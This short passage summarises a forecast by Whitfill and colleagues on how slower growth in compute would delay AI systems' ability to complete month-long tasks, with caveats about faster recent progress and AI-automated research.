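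Whitfill and colleagues expect AI systems to improve more slowly if growth in compute slows in the next few years. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because laboratories have less compute both for training and for finding better methods. If the model also accounts for the work of human researchers, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45 per cent instead. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, they expect systems to complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its earlier rate. For an 80 per cent success rate on these tasks, they expect the slowdown to cause a delay of seven years.

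The forecast starts from the seven-month doubling time, but recent models have improved faster than that. It also assumes that compute for experiments, not the supply of researchers, limits the discovery of better methods. If AI systems took over much of the research and could find better methods without more experiments, ability could keep growing quickly even after growth in compute slowed.
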